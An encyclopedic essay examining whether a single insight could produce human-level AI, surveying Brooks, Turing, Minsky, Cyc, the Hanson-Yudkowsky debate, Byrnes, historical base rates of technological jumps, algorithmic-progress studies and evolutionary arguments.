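# The "silver bullet" hypothesis about AI: could a single insight produce human-level intelligence?

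## What a silver bullet for AI would be

The silver bullet hypothesis is the claim that one insight, or a very few, would be enough to get from existing AI to human-level AI. An insight here is a new idea that someone can state briefly and that lets people build what they could not build before. Human-level AI is a system that can do, or learn to do, nearly all the cognitive work people do, about as well as they do it. Those who reject the hypothesis mostly hold the many-pieces view, which is that human-level AI needs a large number of separate advances, none of them decisive alone. Much of the argument has been about biology, because evolution produced the only system that everybody agrees has human-level intelligence.

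Forecasters care about the number of missing insights because it bears on when human-level AI will come, how abruptly, and who will build it. Tyler explains why in *The number of insights before superintelligence*, an undated talk. If a sudden theoretical breakthrough is enough, it could come at almost any time, and rapid change becomes more likely when it does. If the job is a long and complicated engineering effort, forecasters can project its length from the progress so far, and its effects will probably arrive over a longer period. A large organisation will probably do the work, since few people have the resources to run such an effort themselves. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, also linked ideas to dates. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that most researchers in the field thought human-level intelligence needed new fundamental ideas, and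 that for this reason nobody could predict when it would arrive.

The question also arises in the debate over "takeoff", the speed at which AI goes from modest to transformative. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, contrasts a breakthrough inside a small group with a continuous acceleration across a large firm or the wider economy. He expects the gradual version, arguing that a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the thing itself, so somebody will build it first. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a sudden version in which some single key insight separates "mere brute-force pattern matchers" from "true intelligence", and AI systems jump from far below human level to human level or past it when researchers find that insight. In practice, the difference matters mostly because it affects how much warning people get. Outsiders can watch a long engineering project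 and prepare for its completion, but they may see nothing unusual in the month before someone has a decisive idea.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "silver bullet" comes from software engineering. Fred Brooks, a computer scientist who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, used it for a breakthrough that managers badly wanted but that he thought they would not get. In folklore, silver bullets kill werewolves, which change from something familiar into monsters. Brooks compared them to software projects, which can look innocent at first and then miss their schedules and exceed their budgets. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) argued that no single development in technology or management promised by itself even a tenfold improvement within a decade in the productivity, reliability or simplicity of software.

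His reasoning rests on a distinction he took from Aristotle, between essential complexity, which is difficulty in the problem itself, and accidental complexity, which comes from the tools people use to solve it. For example, a programmer writing a payroll program in machine code has to decide which register holds the running total, where in memory the next figure sits, and which instruction to jump to at the end of the list. In a high-level language, whose statements resemble algebra or English, the same work takes a line or two, and the programmer no longer has to deal with registers and jumps. But the program must still handle tax rules and overtime agreements in any language, because they are part of the payroll problem itself.

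Brooks credits high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, the largest he knew of, and his arithmetic explains why he expected nothing like it again. If a fraction *a* of the effort in building software is accidental, a tool that removes all of that effort and leaves the rest unchanged multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − *a*). The gain is twofold if half the effort is accidental, fivefold if four-fifths is, and tenfold only if nine-tenths is. Brooks doubted that nine-tenths of programmers' work in 1986 was still accidental. The same formula implies that at least four-fifths of their work was accidental before high-level languages, but the gain from removing that effort can't be repeated.

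Brooks considered AI as a possible silver bullet for software but did not believe it was one. One of his reasons is close to the many-pieces view. He observed that the techniques for recognising speech seemed to have little in common with those for recognising images, and that both differed from expert systems, the programs of the time that reasoned from rules collected from human specialists. But he was describing the AI of the 1980s, and he was asking what AI could do for software, whereas the silver bullet hypothesis concerns what a single idea could do for AI.

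Much of Brooks's argument still applies to AI. He contrasted software engineers with physicists, who work in the belief that unifying principles underlie the complexity they study. Software engineers can't rely on that belief, because much of the complexity they face is arbitrary. Their programs have to fit institutions and systems that different people designed in different ways. Making a program bigger also means adding new and different elements, whereas a builder can often repeat the old ones. People who accept the silver bullet hypothesis are in effect betting that intelligence resembles what physicists study, while those who hold the many-pieces view are betting that it resembles software. Brooks's paper can't settle which is right, because its explanation of why payroll systems and operating systems are complicated relies heavily on human institutions, which played no part in designing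 the brain.

The many-pieces view is also compatible with fast progress. Brooks expected a disciplined effort across many innovations to produce the tenfold gain that no single one would. A large, well-funded field can work through many pieces quickly.

Writers on AI use several terms that mean nearly the same thing as "silver bullet". Tyler uses "magic bullet". The wiki page *Secret sauce for intelligence* lists others, including "one algorithm", "simple core algorithm" and "lumpy AI progress". Progress in a field is lumpy to the extent that it comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. The page places the disagreement over silver bullets at or near the core of a well-known debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

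### Four claims that people run together

The labels are not quite synonyms, and *Secret sauce for intelligence* itself hedges on whether they mark one disagreement or a cluster of them. At least four claims travel under the name:

1. Intelligence has a short description.
2. That description is easy to find.
3. Few discoveries remain between existing AI and human-level AI.
4. The last discovery will have a sudden effect.

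The claims on this list run from "intelligence is simple" to "one day soon somebody will switch it on". Each claim can be true while the next one is false, so every step needs its own argument.

The description length of a thing, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The first million digits of pi have a small description length because a program of a few lines can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a large one, since no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. For intelligence, it is natural to measure the machinery that learns, not everything an adult has learned with it. A child picks up French from the people around her, so a program for a newborn's ability to learn need not contain any French.

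As McCarthy notes, proving that a given program is the shortest, or even close to the shortest, is an unsolvable problem. A working program shows that the shortest description is at most that long, but no general method can rule out a shorter one. Supporters of the silver bullet hypothesis could therefore in principle prove their case on this point by producing a short working program, while their opponents can only offer reasons for doubt.

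A short program can still be very hard to find. There are 2 to the power 1,000 programs of exactly 1,000 bits (125 characters, or a line or two of print), which is roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros. A machine that tested a billion billion of them a second would take more than 10 to the power 275 years to try them all. Researchers instead follow clues and improve on things that partly work, but a short algorithm that achieves nothing until it is complete would give them very little to follow. The difficulty also depends on who or what is searching. *Secret sauce for intelligence* remarks that if there is a secret sauce, evolution's blind search has already found it once, and machine-learning systems that search in a comparable way might find it before any human theorist does.

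Even if the central idea is both short and easy, many discoveries may remain. Tyler's example is flight, where a few basic principles were followed by a complex engineering project with many sub-problems. By 1810 the English engineer George Cayley had set out the principle of the fixed-wing aircraft, which uses a rigid surface for lift and a separate source of thrust. Before the Wright brothers flew in 1903, inventors still had to develop light engines, efficient propellers and a way to steer, none of which anyone could have deduced from Cayley's principle.

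Even if nothing is left to discover, the effect may still be gradual, because a known algorithm may need more hardware than is available. Suppose that the right algorithm needs a computer a thousand times larger than anyone can afford, and that the price of computing halves every two years. The wait is then about twenty years, during which people run smaller versions that work somewhat less well. The research group AI Impacts argues that if researchers already have the one algorithm for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly what "human-level AI" means here), then what remains is probably to accumulate enough hardware to run it, and one would usually expect continuous progress. McCarthy, however, thought in 2007 that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. If he was right, the missing idea would take effect almost as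 soon as someone wrote it down as code. Whether an insight has a sudden effect therefore depends partly on how much spare computing power is available when it comes.

Past technologies give some evidence about how sudden an advance in AI might be. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Machine chess had a jump of a bit over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in any technology, and AI Impacts had verified around five at the time. It replies to the "one algorithm" argument that society has invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare, so even if simple inventions cause more jumps than complicated ones, they can't cause them often.

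That is decent evidence against a sudden effect but hardly any against a short description, and *Secret sauce for intelligence* makes the same distinction. AI Impacts also deliberately left out of its count cases in which a measure goes from zero to something, as when the first scooter appears. Someone who expects a jump could say that the first human-level AI will be such a case. AI Impacts answers that an important novelty should also show up on some broader measure that people were already tracking, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and that jumps on those measures are rare.

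### All it takes, or the last piece missing

"Few discoveries remain" is also ambiguous. It could mean that intelligence consists of a single idea, and whoever has it can build the rest without much trouble. Or it could mean that intelligence requires many insights, and researchers already have all but one.

An insight can be decisive without being enough on its own. A mechanical clock can't keep time without its escapement, the part that lets the gears advance one tooth at a time. Adding the escapement to an otherwise complete clock makes it work, but someone who had only the idea of an escapement would still have to invent the gears. Writers on AI use a similar picture. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone adds the last gear. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*,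 says the "recalcitrance" of AI algorithms, or how strongly they resist efforts to improve them, could be very low if researchers find a single last key insight when much else is ready. The last piece need not be a major idea. *Secret sauce for intelligence* uses "missing gear" for a minor adjustment that happens to complete the design and "secret sauce" for a real breakthrough.

Both readings fall under the silver bullet hypothesis because it counts the steps from existing AI rather than from nothing. If one insight is all it takes, decades of work on other parts of the problem are a poor guide to how close human-level AI is, and an outsider with the right idea could overtake everyone. If one insight is the last piece, the date depends on how fast the other pieces are found, and the group most likely to benefit is one that already has them. Proving that intelligence has a thousand parts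 would refute the stronger reading, that one insight is all it takes, but not the weaker one, because only one of those parts might still be missing. Arguments from evolution are mostly about how many parts there are, so they bear directly on the stronger reading and only indirectly on the weaker one.

There are also positions between needing a single insight and needing many. According to Guillén Torres in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy joked in 1978 that success in AI would take five Faradays, two Maxwells, 1.7 Einsteins and three-tenths of the money that went into the Manhattan Project. Nearly nine great physicists is too many for a silver bullet, but far fewer than someone who thinks intelligence has many separate pieces would ask for.

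### The biological background

The evolutionary arguments use a few biological terms. DNA is the long molecule, shaped like a twisted ladder, that carries inherited information. A base pair is one rung of that ladder and the smallest unit of DNA length. A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell reads to make a particular protein or other working molecule. Natural selection is the process by which inherited variants become more common over generations because they help their bearers leave more offspring. The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, a few millimetres thick in humans, and is responsible for much of perception, planning and language.

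The dates below are rounded, and the oldest are the least certain.

| Time before present | Event |
|---|---|
| About 600 million years | First nervous systems, in simple sea animals |
| A little over 200 million years | First mammals |
| About 60 million years | First primates (genetic estimates tend to be older than the fossils) |
| 6 to 7 million years | The ancestors of humans and of chimpanzees separate |
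| About 3 million years | Upright-walking human relatives with brains of a little over 400 cubic centimetres, near the size of a chimpanzee's |
| From about 2 million to 300,000 years | Most of the growth towards the modern human average of about 1,350 cubic centimetres |
| About 5,000 years | First writing |

By these figures, roughly 99 percent of the history of nervous systems came before the human and chimpanzee lines split. Supporters of the many-pieces view emphasize that long period, while supporters of the silver bullet hypothesis emphasize the last 1 percent or so, when the brain tripled in volume. Writing appeared only in the last thousandth of one percent. People with brains about as large as modern ones lived for some 300,000 years without it, so at least part of what separates modern humans from apes came after brain size had stopped increasing.

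## One insight or many pieces: the dispute among AI researchers

AI researchers have disagreed since the field began about how many ideas intelligence needs. They base much of what they say on their experience of writing programs rather than on biology. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, guessed that a program able to pass for a person in typed conversation would need no more than about a billion binary digits. He could write roughly a thousand digits a day, so sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded nothing. That comes to 3,000 person-years, and Turing wanted a quicker method.

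Turing proposed to program the mind of a child and then educate it. He thought a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and he hoped the mechanism would be small enough to program easily. If he was right, programmers only have to write the part that learns, because adults acquire nearly everything they know through it. He didn't expect to get the mechanism right the first time, so he suggested building one child machine, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another.

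Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, thought intelligence required many mechanisms. His book *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes the mind as a large collection of small processes, called agents, none of them intelligent by itself. When a child stacks blocks, an agent called Builder does little more than activate separate agents to find a block, get it and put it on the tower. Getting a block in turn requires agents for grasping and moving. In the section *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, Minsky wrote that no magical trick makes people intelligent, and that the power of intelligence comes from the diversity of its parts and not from "any single, perfect principle". *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) opens with a passage that puts the number of specialised subsystems in the brain in the thousands.

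Turing and Minsky disagree less than they seem to. A simple learner could develop thousands of specialised parts from experience, much as a chess player who starts with only the rules develops separate habits for openings and endgames. So finding many parts in an adult mind doesn't show that a programmer would have to design them. Minsky's argument counts against Turing only if many of the parts must exist before learning starts. Minsky did believe this, because he thought our species had evolved many of its methods, but introspection about adult thinking can't establish it.

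### Cyc and the bet on content

Douglas Lenat, an American AI researcher, ran the most expensive test of the many-pieces view. Around 1980 he built EURISKO, a program that used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to search for good designs and to improve its own heuristics. It designed fleets that won a national wargaming tournament in 1981 and 1982, but it gradually stopped improving itself. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, including things too obvious for any encyclopedia to mention, such as that people stop buying things once they die.

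Lenat and his colleague Ramanathan Guha denied that there were any undiscovered "Maxwell's equations of thought." James Clerk Maxwell's equations describe electricity, magnetism and light in a few lines, and Lenat and Guha thought that people who hoped for something similar in AI were putting off the real work. In 1993 they wrote that researchers could make only limited progress by adjusting the architecture of an empty system, and that somebody would eventually have to supply the content. They expected people to enter knowledge by hand only until Cyc had enough of it to learn the rest by reading ordinary text.

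Building Cyc up to about 30 million assertions took some $200 million and 2,000 person-years, two-thirds of the labour Turing had hoped to avoid. The company behind it survived on government and commercial contracts, but Cyc never reached the point where it would take over its own education. Yudkowsky was already calling it a failure in 1998. Hanson was more forgiving in 2011, suggesting that Cyc might not have enough content yet, or might have the wrong content or format.

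Cyc's history is strong evidence against entering knowledge by hand, especially now that language models pick up a great deal of common sense from text. It's weaker evidence against the many-pieces view in general, because Lenat's plan partly resembled a silver bullet. He thought that a single shortage, of knowledge, held AI back and that learning would speed up rapidly once his team had filled it.

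### Hanson's one-page test

Hanson proposed a test of the silver bullet hypothesis in 1998, on a mailing list for futurists. If most progress in AI came from half a dozen big insights, he wrote, they should all fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. That was plainly false, so he concluded that AI depended on many little insights that take years of reading and experience to collect.

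Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, answered with a counterexample from physics. The essential idea of general relativity fits in two sentences: gravity is a curvature of space-time rather than a force, and an object in free fall follows a straight line through four dimensions. Understanding those sentences takes years. Yudkowsky denied that this made relativity a heap of little insights, calling it one big, complex insight into science, a structure that contains insights of every size.

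Yudkowsky then wrote part of Hanson's page himself, with about a line on each of five AI systems or approaches. For neural networks, he wrote that a pattern should be captured in many small trainable elements instead of programmed explicitly. For EURISKO, he wrote that heuristics which apply to any domain can also apply to heuristics. Hanson had objected that Lenat himself drew the opposite lesson from EURISKO, that researchers had already found most of the big wins. Yudkowsky replied that Lenat was wrong, because Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and then failed with many small ones.

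The relativity example seriously weakens Hanson's test, but it also supports part of his view. A physicist in 1915 could use Einstein's idea because she already knew a great deal of geometry and mechanics, so a page written for her could leave out most of the knowledge the idea depends on. Hanson asked whether a page could turn a novice into an expert, whereas the silver bullet hypothesis requires only that a page could let an expert build what she couldn't build before. His test is therefore evidence against the claim that one insight is all it takes, but little evidence against the claim that one insight is the last missing piece. The test also covers only known insights, since nobody in 1998 could have put an undiscovered idea on the page, however powerful it was.

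In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which he wrote in 2002 and published in 2007, Yudkowsky criticised AI researchers for seeking one simple principle behind intelligence and attributed this to envy of physics. He described intelligence as a system of many interdependent subsystems that follows a complex set of principles, a view close to Minsky's. It is therefore a poor summary of his views to say that he thinks intelligence is simple, though his description is compatible with his position in the debates with Hanson, since a mind with many parts may still depend on a few powerful discoveries.

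### The debate over lumpiness

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length in late 2008 on the blog they then shared, and again in June 2011 in front of an audience at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects both rounds. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else.

By "insight" Yudkowsky meant abstract knowledge that makes many problems tractable at once, as calculus did. In 2011 he described a small team that finds some deep new insights, combines them with other researchers' published work, and builds a self-reprogramming AI in its basement. In this scenario the team's insights are decisive, but they depend on much earlier work by others.

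Hanson thought such a scenario possible and worth some people's time, but unlikely. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson 2011), he said the key issue was how "chunky" and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. "Chunky" here means the same as "lumpy". For one team to get far ahead of the rest, its first insight has to produce an AI that finds further insights faster than all the other teams combined, and those insights have to make it so good at learning that it overtakes the world's accumulated knowledge within weeks. Hanson didn't count fast computers or the ease of copying software as part of this advantage, since every competing team would have them.

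Hanson's historical test case was Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who led the invention of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart set out a plan for computer tools that would help their makers build better tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if a few key insights could give a small group a runaway lead, this group should have had one, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. He thought this was because a tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's cycle of using tools to build better tools was too weak to be a fair test, because the tools made people somewhat more productive without changing their brains, whereas an AI would be rewriting the system that does the inventing.

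Yudkowsky gave six reasons in 2011 for expecting powerful insights to remain undiscovered. Two of them compare humans with chimpanzees. Here are the other four, with Hanson's replies:

| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, so they seem to share some common factor. | The cause could be brain chemistry, or that people with one ability tend to marry people with another. Clever people needn't have a different brain architecture. |
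| People make many systematic errors in reasoning, which a better design could avoid. | Any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and cost. Cheaper computing will buy more accuracy without a new architecture. |
| People invented science, and it then sped up progress in many fields. | Science needed enough people in communication with one another. Nobody's brain had to change. |
| Researchers who aim at general intelligence concentrate on architecture and share little content. | They are a small minority. Most AI researchers collect and implement small insights. |

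Hanson's replies show that each fact can be explained without a hidden insight, but they don't rule one out. To argue against one, he relied on the history of innovation and on his own career. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, quotes him as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. Older researchers had told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. He also thought that most successes came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power.

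This is useful testimony about the architectures people had tried on the computers of the 1980s and early 1990s. But it doesn't cover architectures no one had discovered, and some differences between architectures may appear only on larger computers.

### What the number of pieces does to a forecast

Hanson was interested in lumpiness partly because it affects forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, held in 2019, he supposed for illustration that human-level AI was two centuries away on average. If it arrived in a single lump, it would have about a one in 200 chance of arriving next year, which is high enough to worry about. If it arrived in many small steps, it would take about two centuries, give or take perhaps ten percent.

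A simple model reproduces Hanson's figures. Suppose that human-level AI needs *k* discoveries, one after another, and that each has the same chance of coming in any given year, however long people have already waited for it. If all *k* take 200 years on average, the standard deviation, which measures how far the actual time typically falls from the average, is 200/√*k* years. For *k* = 1 it is 200 years, and the chance of success within ten years is about 5 percent. For *k* = 100 it is 20 years, or ten percent of the average, which matches Hanson's figure. Even for *k* = 12, the chance of making all the discoveries within ten years is less than one in a billion.

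The model assumes that forecasters know the average, which they don't. It also assumes that people make discoveries one at a time, but many groups work at once and may have AI to help them. So the many-pieces view makes an arrival date easier to predict only if forecasters can tell how many pieces are left and how fast they are being found.

Few people have estimated how many insights are needed. Grace (2016), in *Joscha Bach on remaining steps to human-level AI*, reports an estimate by Bach, a cognitive scientist, that researchers still need to understand between 12 and 200 regularities comparable to backpropagation. Backpropagation works out how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error, so that training can correct it. Bach based his range on the gaps he could identify and on the complexity of the genome. The low end is not far above the nearly nine great physicists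 in McCarthy's joke, and the high end would fill textbooks, so the range covers most of the disagreement between the two camps.

Tyler asked when the insights occur rather than how many there are. If machine intelligence is like flight, he suggested, its main insights are that intelligence is an adaptive learning process and that large numbers of simple computing parts can carry it out. People had both ideas long ago, which would mean that the field is already in its engineering phase. He pointed to speech recognition, where a shortage of hardware couldn't fully explain the slow progress. But he also gave a good reason to distrust his comparison. Solved problems may be systematically easier than unsolved ones, so a sample of finished inventions could make any unfinished one look simpler than it is.

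### The case for a small core

In one sense, a short recipe for intelligence already exists. AIXI, a mathematical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. The definition fits on a page, but no computer can carry it out exactly. A restricted version, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for at most *t* steps, so every decision takes on the order of *t* × 2 to the power *l* steps. At *l* = 1,000, that is the same hopeless search through 1,000-bit programs as before. Tomasik cites the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's conclusion that general intelligence is trivial without limits on time and memory, and that coping with those limits is critical to intelligence. A useful silver bullet would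 therefore have to be an idea about efficiency, and AIXI's short definition is no evidence that such an idea is equally short.

The programmer John Carmack, best known for the games *Doom* and *Quake*, said in 2022 that the code for AGI would probably run to tens of thousands of lines rather than millions, so that one person could conceivably write it, and that only a few key ideas were missing. At ten finished lines a day and 250 working days a year, 30,000 lines would take one programmer twelve years. His estimate covers only the code that still has to be written. It excludes the chips, compilers and software libraries that the code would rely on, which embody a great many other people's ideas.

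Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has the most developed recent version of the view. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that large language models lack it. He expects somebody to find a different, brain-like kind of AI, which will then need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent. By superintelligence, he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He contrasts his estimate with *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast scenario in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. He expects theTRANSITION to take at most two calendar years and guesses that a single consumer graphics card could train such a system.

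Byrnes's main evidence is biological: he takes the human cortex to be more or less a single learning algorithm. He also argues from how different systems learn. Language models imitate human text, so they become useful early and then, he thinks, have trouble getting past what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better takes very little more. He argues that anyone who expects slow progress beyond that point must name a bottleneck that lets the system do impressive things but would take hundreds of person-years to overcome, and he can't think of one.

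An obvious objection is that someone would have found such a powerful idea by now if it existed. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies seldom advance suddenly because of an idea that people could have had years earlier, but he lists exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 that was still open when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. Causal inference is a closer parallel because the answer turned out to be simple. Byrnes says researchers were confused for decades about how to draw conclusions about cause and effect, until Judea Pearl and others provided a simple framework.

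Byrnes's figure of 0 to 30 person-years covers only the work left once the new approach is clearly relevant to AGI, and he says that most of the work comes before then. He also expects researchers who get stuck to borrow details from about 100,000 existing papers on the brain. This makes his core look more like the last missing piece than like all that intelligence requires. And since he derives the forecast mainly from his belief in a simple core, the forecast can't also count as evidence for that belief. Christiano's argument about slightly worse versions applies here too. If an incomplete brain-like system is any use, somebody will sell it and improve it in public. Byrnes therefore has to hold that the incomplete versions are nearly useless, and his support for this is the comparison with AlphaZero.

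### Large jumps in past technology

Arguments about what an undiscovered idea would be like tend to stay unresolved, so several researchers have counted how often large jumps happened in the past. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 21 case studies and 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The team again measured jumps in years of ordinary progress, calling a jump large if it equalled at least a century of progress and robust if it clearly departed from any plausible continuation of the trend.

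Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that ten events caused large, robust jumps in progress, and another five caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Of the 38 trends studied, 32 percent had at least one large, robust jump. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not very common. Neither of the AI trends in the study, chess programs and image recognition, had a robust jump.

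Her results give two quite different base rates. A typical trend had a large robust jump about once in a thousand years, which is a chance of about 0.1 percent per year, or roughly 5 percent over half a century. But these jumps supplied about 14 percent of all the progress. If human-level AI is a particular level on some trend, the chance that the trend is in a large jump when it passes that level is closer to 14 percent than to 0.1 percent. The 14 percent is probably too high for an ordinary technology, because AI Impacts looked for trends that people suspected of jumping. *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a different sample of 50 technologies, 12 of which had big jumps. If a third of those proved large and robust on closer study, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8 percent.

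Most of the ten events were not silver bullets. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a much larger ship was worth building. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liners, but aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years and entered the record only when they could fly far enough to cross the ocean. Intercontinental missiles set their speed record in much the same way in 1957. In both cases, an ordinary improvement crossed a threshold and allowed many earlier improvements to take effect, as the last missing piece of a machine would.

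Nuclear weapons fit the hypothesis much better. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, and they depended on a physical process that scientists had discovered only a few years earlier. But building them took the Manhattan Project, which cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and they produced no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

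### Large jumps in algorithms

Intelligence may have more in common with algorithms than with ships. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) identified 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. The methods in each family give exact solutions to the same problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new method as an improvement only if it changed how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. For a list of a million items, a method with *n*² steps takes a trillion steps, while one with *n* log *n* steps takes about 20 million, so a single idea can cut the number of steps by a factor of about 50,000.

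About half the families had improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, usually because somebody had found a way to avoid exponential growth in the number of steps. For the optimal binary search tree problem, for example, the obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced that to *n*³, and Hu and Tucker reached roughly *n* log *n* the same year. No exact method has been faster since. The median family gained 15 percent a year on problems with a million items. Sherry and Thompson describe the typical pattern as "large, but infrequent improvements", in contrast to the smooth progress of hardware.

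This is the best statistical support that the few-insights side has, but the method exaggerates it. A programmer who makes a sorting routine 30 percent faster without changing how its steps grow adds nothing to the count, so the count omits most of the small improvements that Hanson emphasizes. Each family also has an exactly defined problem, often with a mathematical limit on how well anyone can solve it, while nobody has such a definition for running a business or raising a child.

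Studies of language models address the question more directly, but they disagree about how much one idea contributed. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They credit a factor of about seven to the transformer, the 2017 network design that nearly all large language models use. Because successive gains multiply, they compare the logarithms of these factors, which puts the transformer's share at about 20 percent, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. By this estimate, the transformer was an important advance, but other improvements account for most of the gain.

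Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models and removed one innovation at a time. Most of the innovations reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. They then compared transformers with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word after another, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. When they extended the curves to the computing budgets of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing the budget between model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two make up 88 percent of the gain, and the transformer alone makes up about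 72 percent.

The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers and the large models of 2023 had thousands of times as many. The transformer also relied on attention, a way of letting a network pick out the relevant earlier words. Other researchers had developed attention for older designs, so the transformer was not a single new idea. Still, the result weakens Hanson's argument from his own career. If the advantage of one architecture over another grows with computing power, a researcher could have worked for nine years on the machines of the 1980s and never seen a large difference, even between designs that later turned out to perform very differently.

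### Why the choice of comparison class decides the result

These studies give very different impressions of how lumpy progress is, mainly because they count different things. Nuclear weapons, for example, were one of the largest jumps on record in power per kilogram but no clear jump in power per dollar. Including less certain jumps, Grace found an average of 4.6 per trend for features of particular products, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 for all other trends. Someone who tracks AI by its score on one test should therefore expect more jumps than someone who tracks its contribution to the economy.

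The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that if an innovation helps more at larger scales, progress can look exponential when measured against an LSTM but be zero over the same years when measured against a transformer. A forecaster who knows only the rate can't tell whether it came from a hundred ideas or from one idea run on increasingly large computers.

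Hanson prefers a very broad class. He points out that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 on, and that the few most-cited papers in any academic field receive only a small share of its citations. The pattern of citations hardly differs between fields, which he takes as a sign that progress is similar everywhere, though it could equally mean that scholars have similar citing habits. His deeper reason is that intelligence covers nearly all mental tasks, and an innovation useful for so many tasks should be rare. He says that academic theories can have simple essences, but that organisms and industrial economies improve through many small changes, and he expects intelligence to be like them.

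Yudkowsky and Byrnes draw the opposite conclusion from the breadth of intelligence. If one mechanism does the learning in every field, improving it raises performance in all of them together, and the history of locomotives is irrelevant. So the choice of whether to calculate the base rate from a broad class of technologies or a narrow class of learning algorithms already depends on whether intelligence is many tools or one, which is the question the base rate was meant to help settle. AI Impacts examined several arguments for treating AGI as an exception to the general record and found them uncompelling, though not decisively so.

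Base rates put some limits on both sides. With a base rate of only 8 or 14 percent, anyone who is nearly certain of a sudden breakthrough needs strong specific evidence. Ruling one out means explaining away the algorithms that suddenly became thousands of times faster. Hanson has said he would be moved by evidence of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a whole system's performance, and in particular by important differences in architecture between the brains of humans and those of other primates.

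## The argument from the long evolution of the brain

Past inventions leave the dispute open, because nobody can show which of them intelligence resembles. The evolution of brains is a more direct guide. The main biological case for the many-pieces view is the long-time argument, which infers the number of parts in intelligence from how long brains took to evolve:

1. Natural selection worked on nervous systems for more than 500 million years, and on primate brains for tens of millions.
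2. Greater intelligence was useful for much of that time.
3. If one simple change had been enough to produce human-level intelligence, evolution would have found it early.
4. Human-level intelligence appeared only recently, so evolution must have assembled it from many parts.
5. Engineers will have to supply those parts too.

Tomasik uses evolution's long history to argue against Turing's plan to program a child's mind and then educate it. He points out that our DNA "accumulated over billions of years through vast numbers of evolutionary 'experiments'". A child machine would need settings that govern how it develops, and he doubts that engineers could make enough measurements to find good ones quickly. Settings that worked early in its development would probably fail later, so designers would have to tune each stage in turn. He allows that a simple procedure might tune the settings automatically,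 but guesses that it would need an enormous amount of computing.

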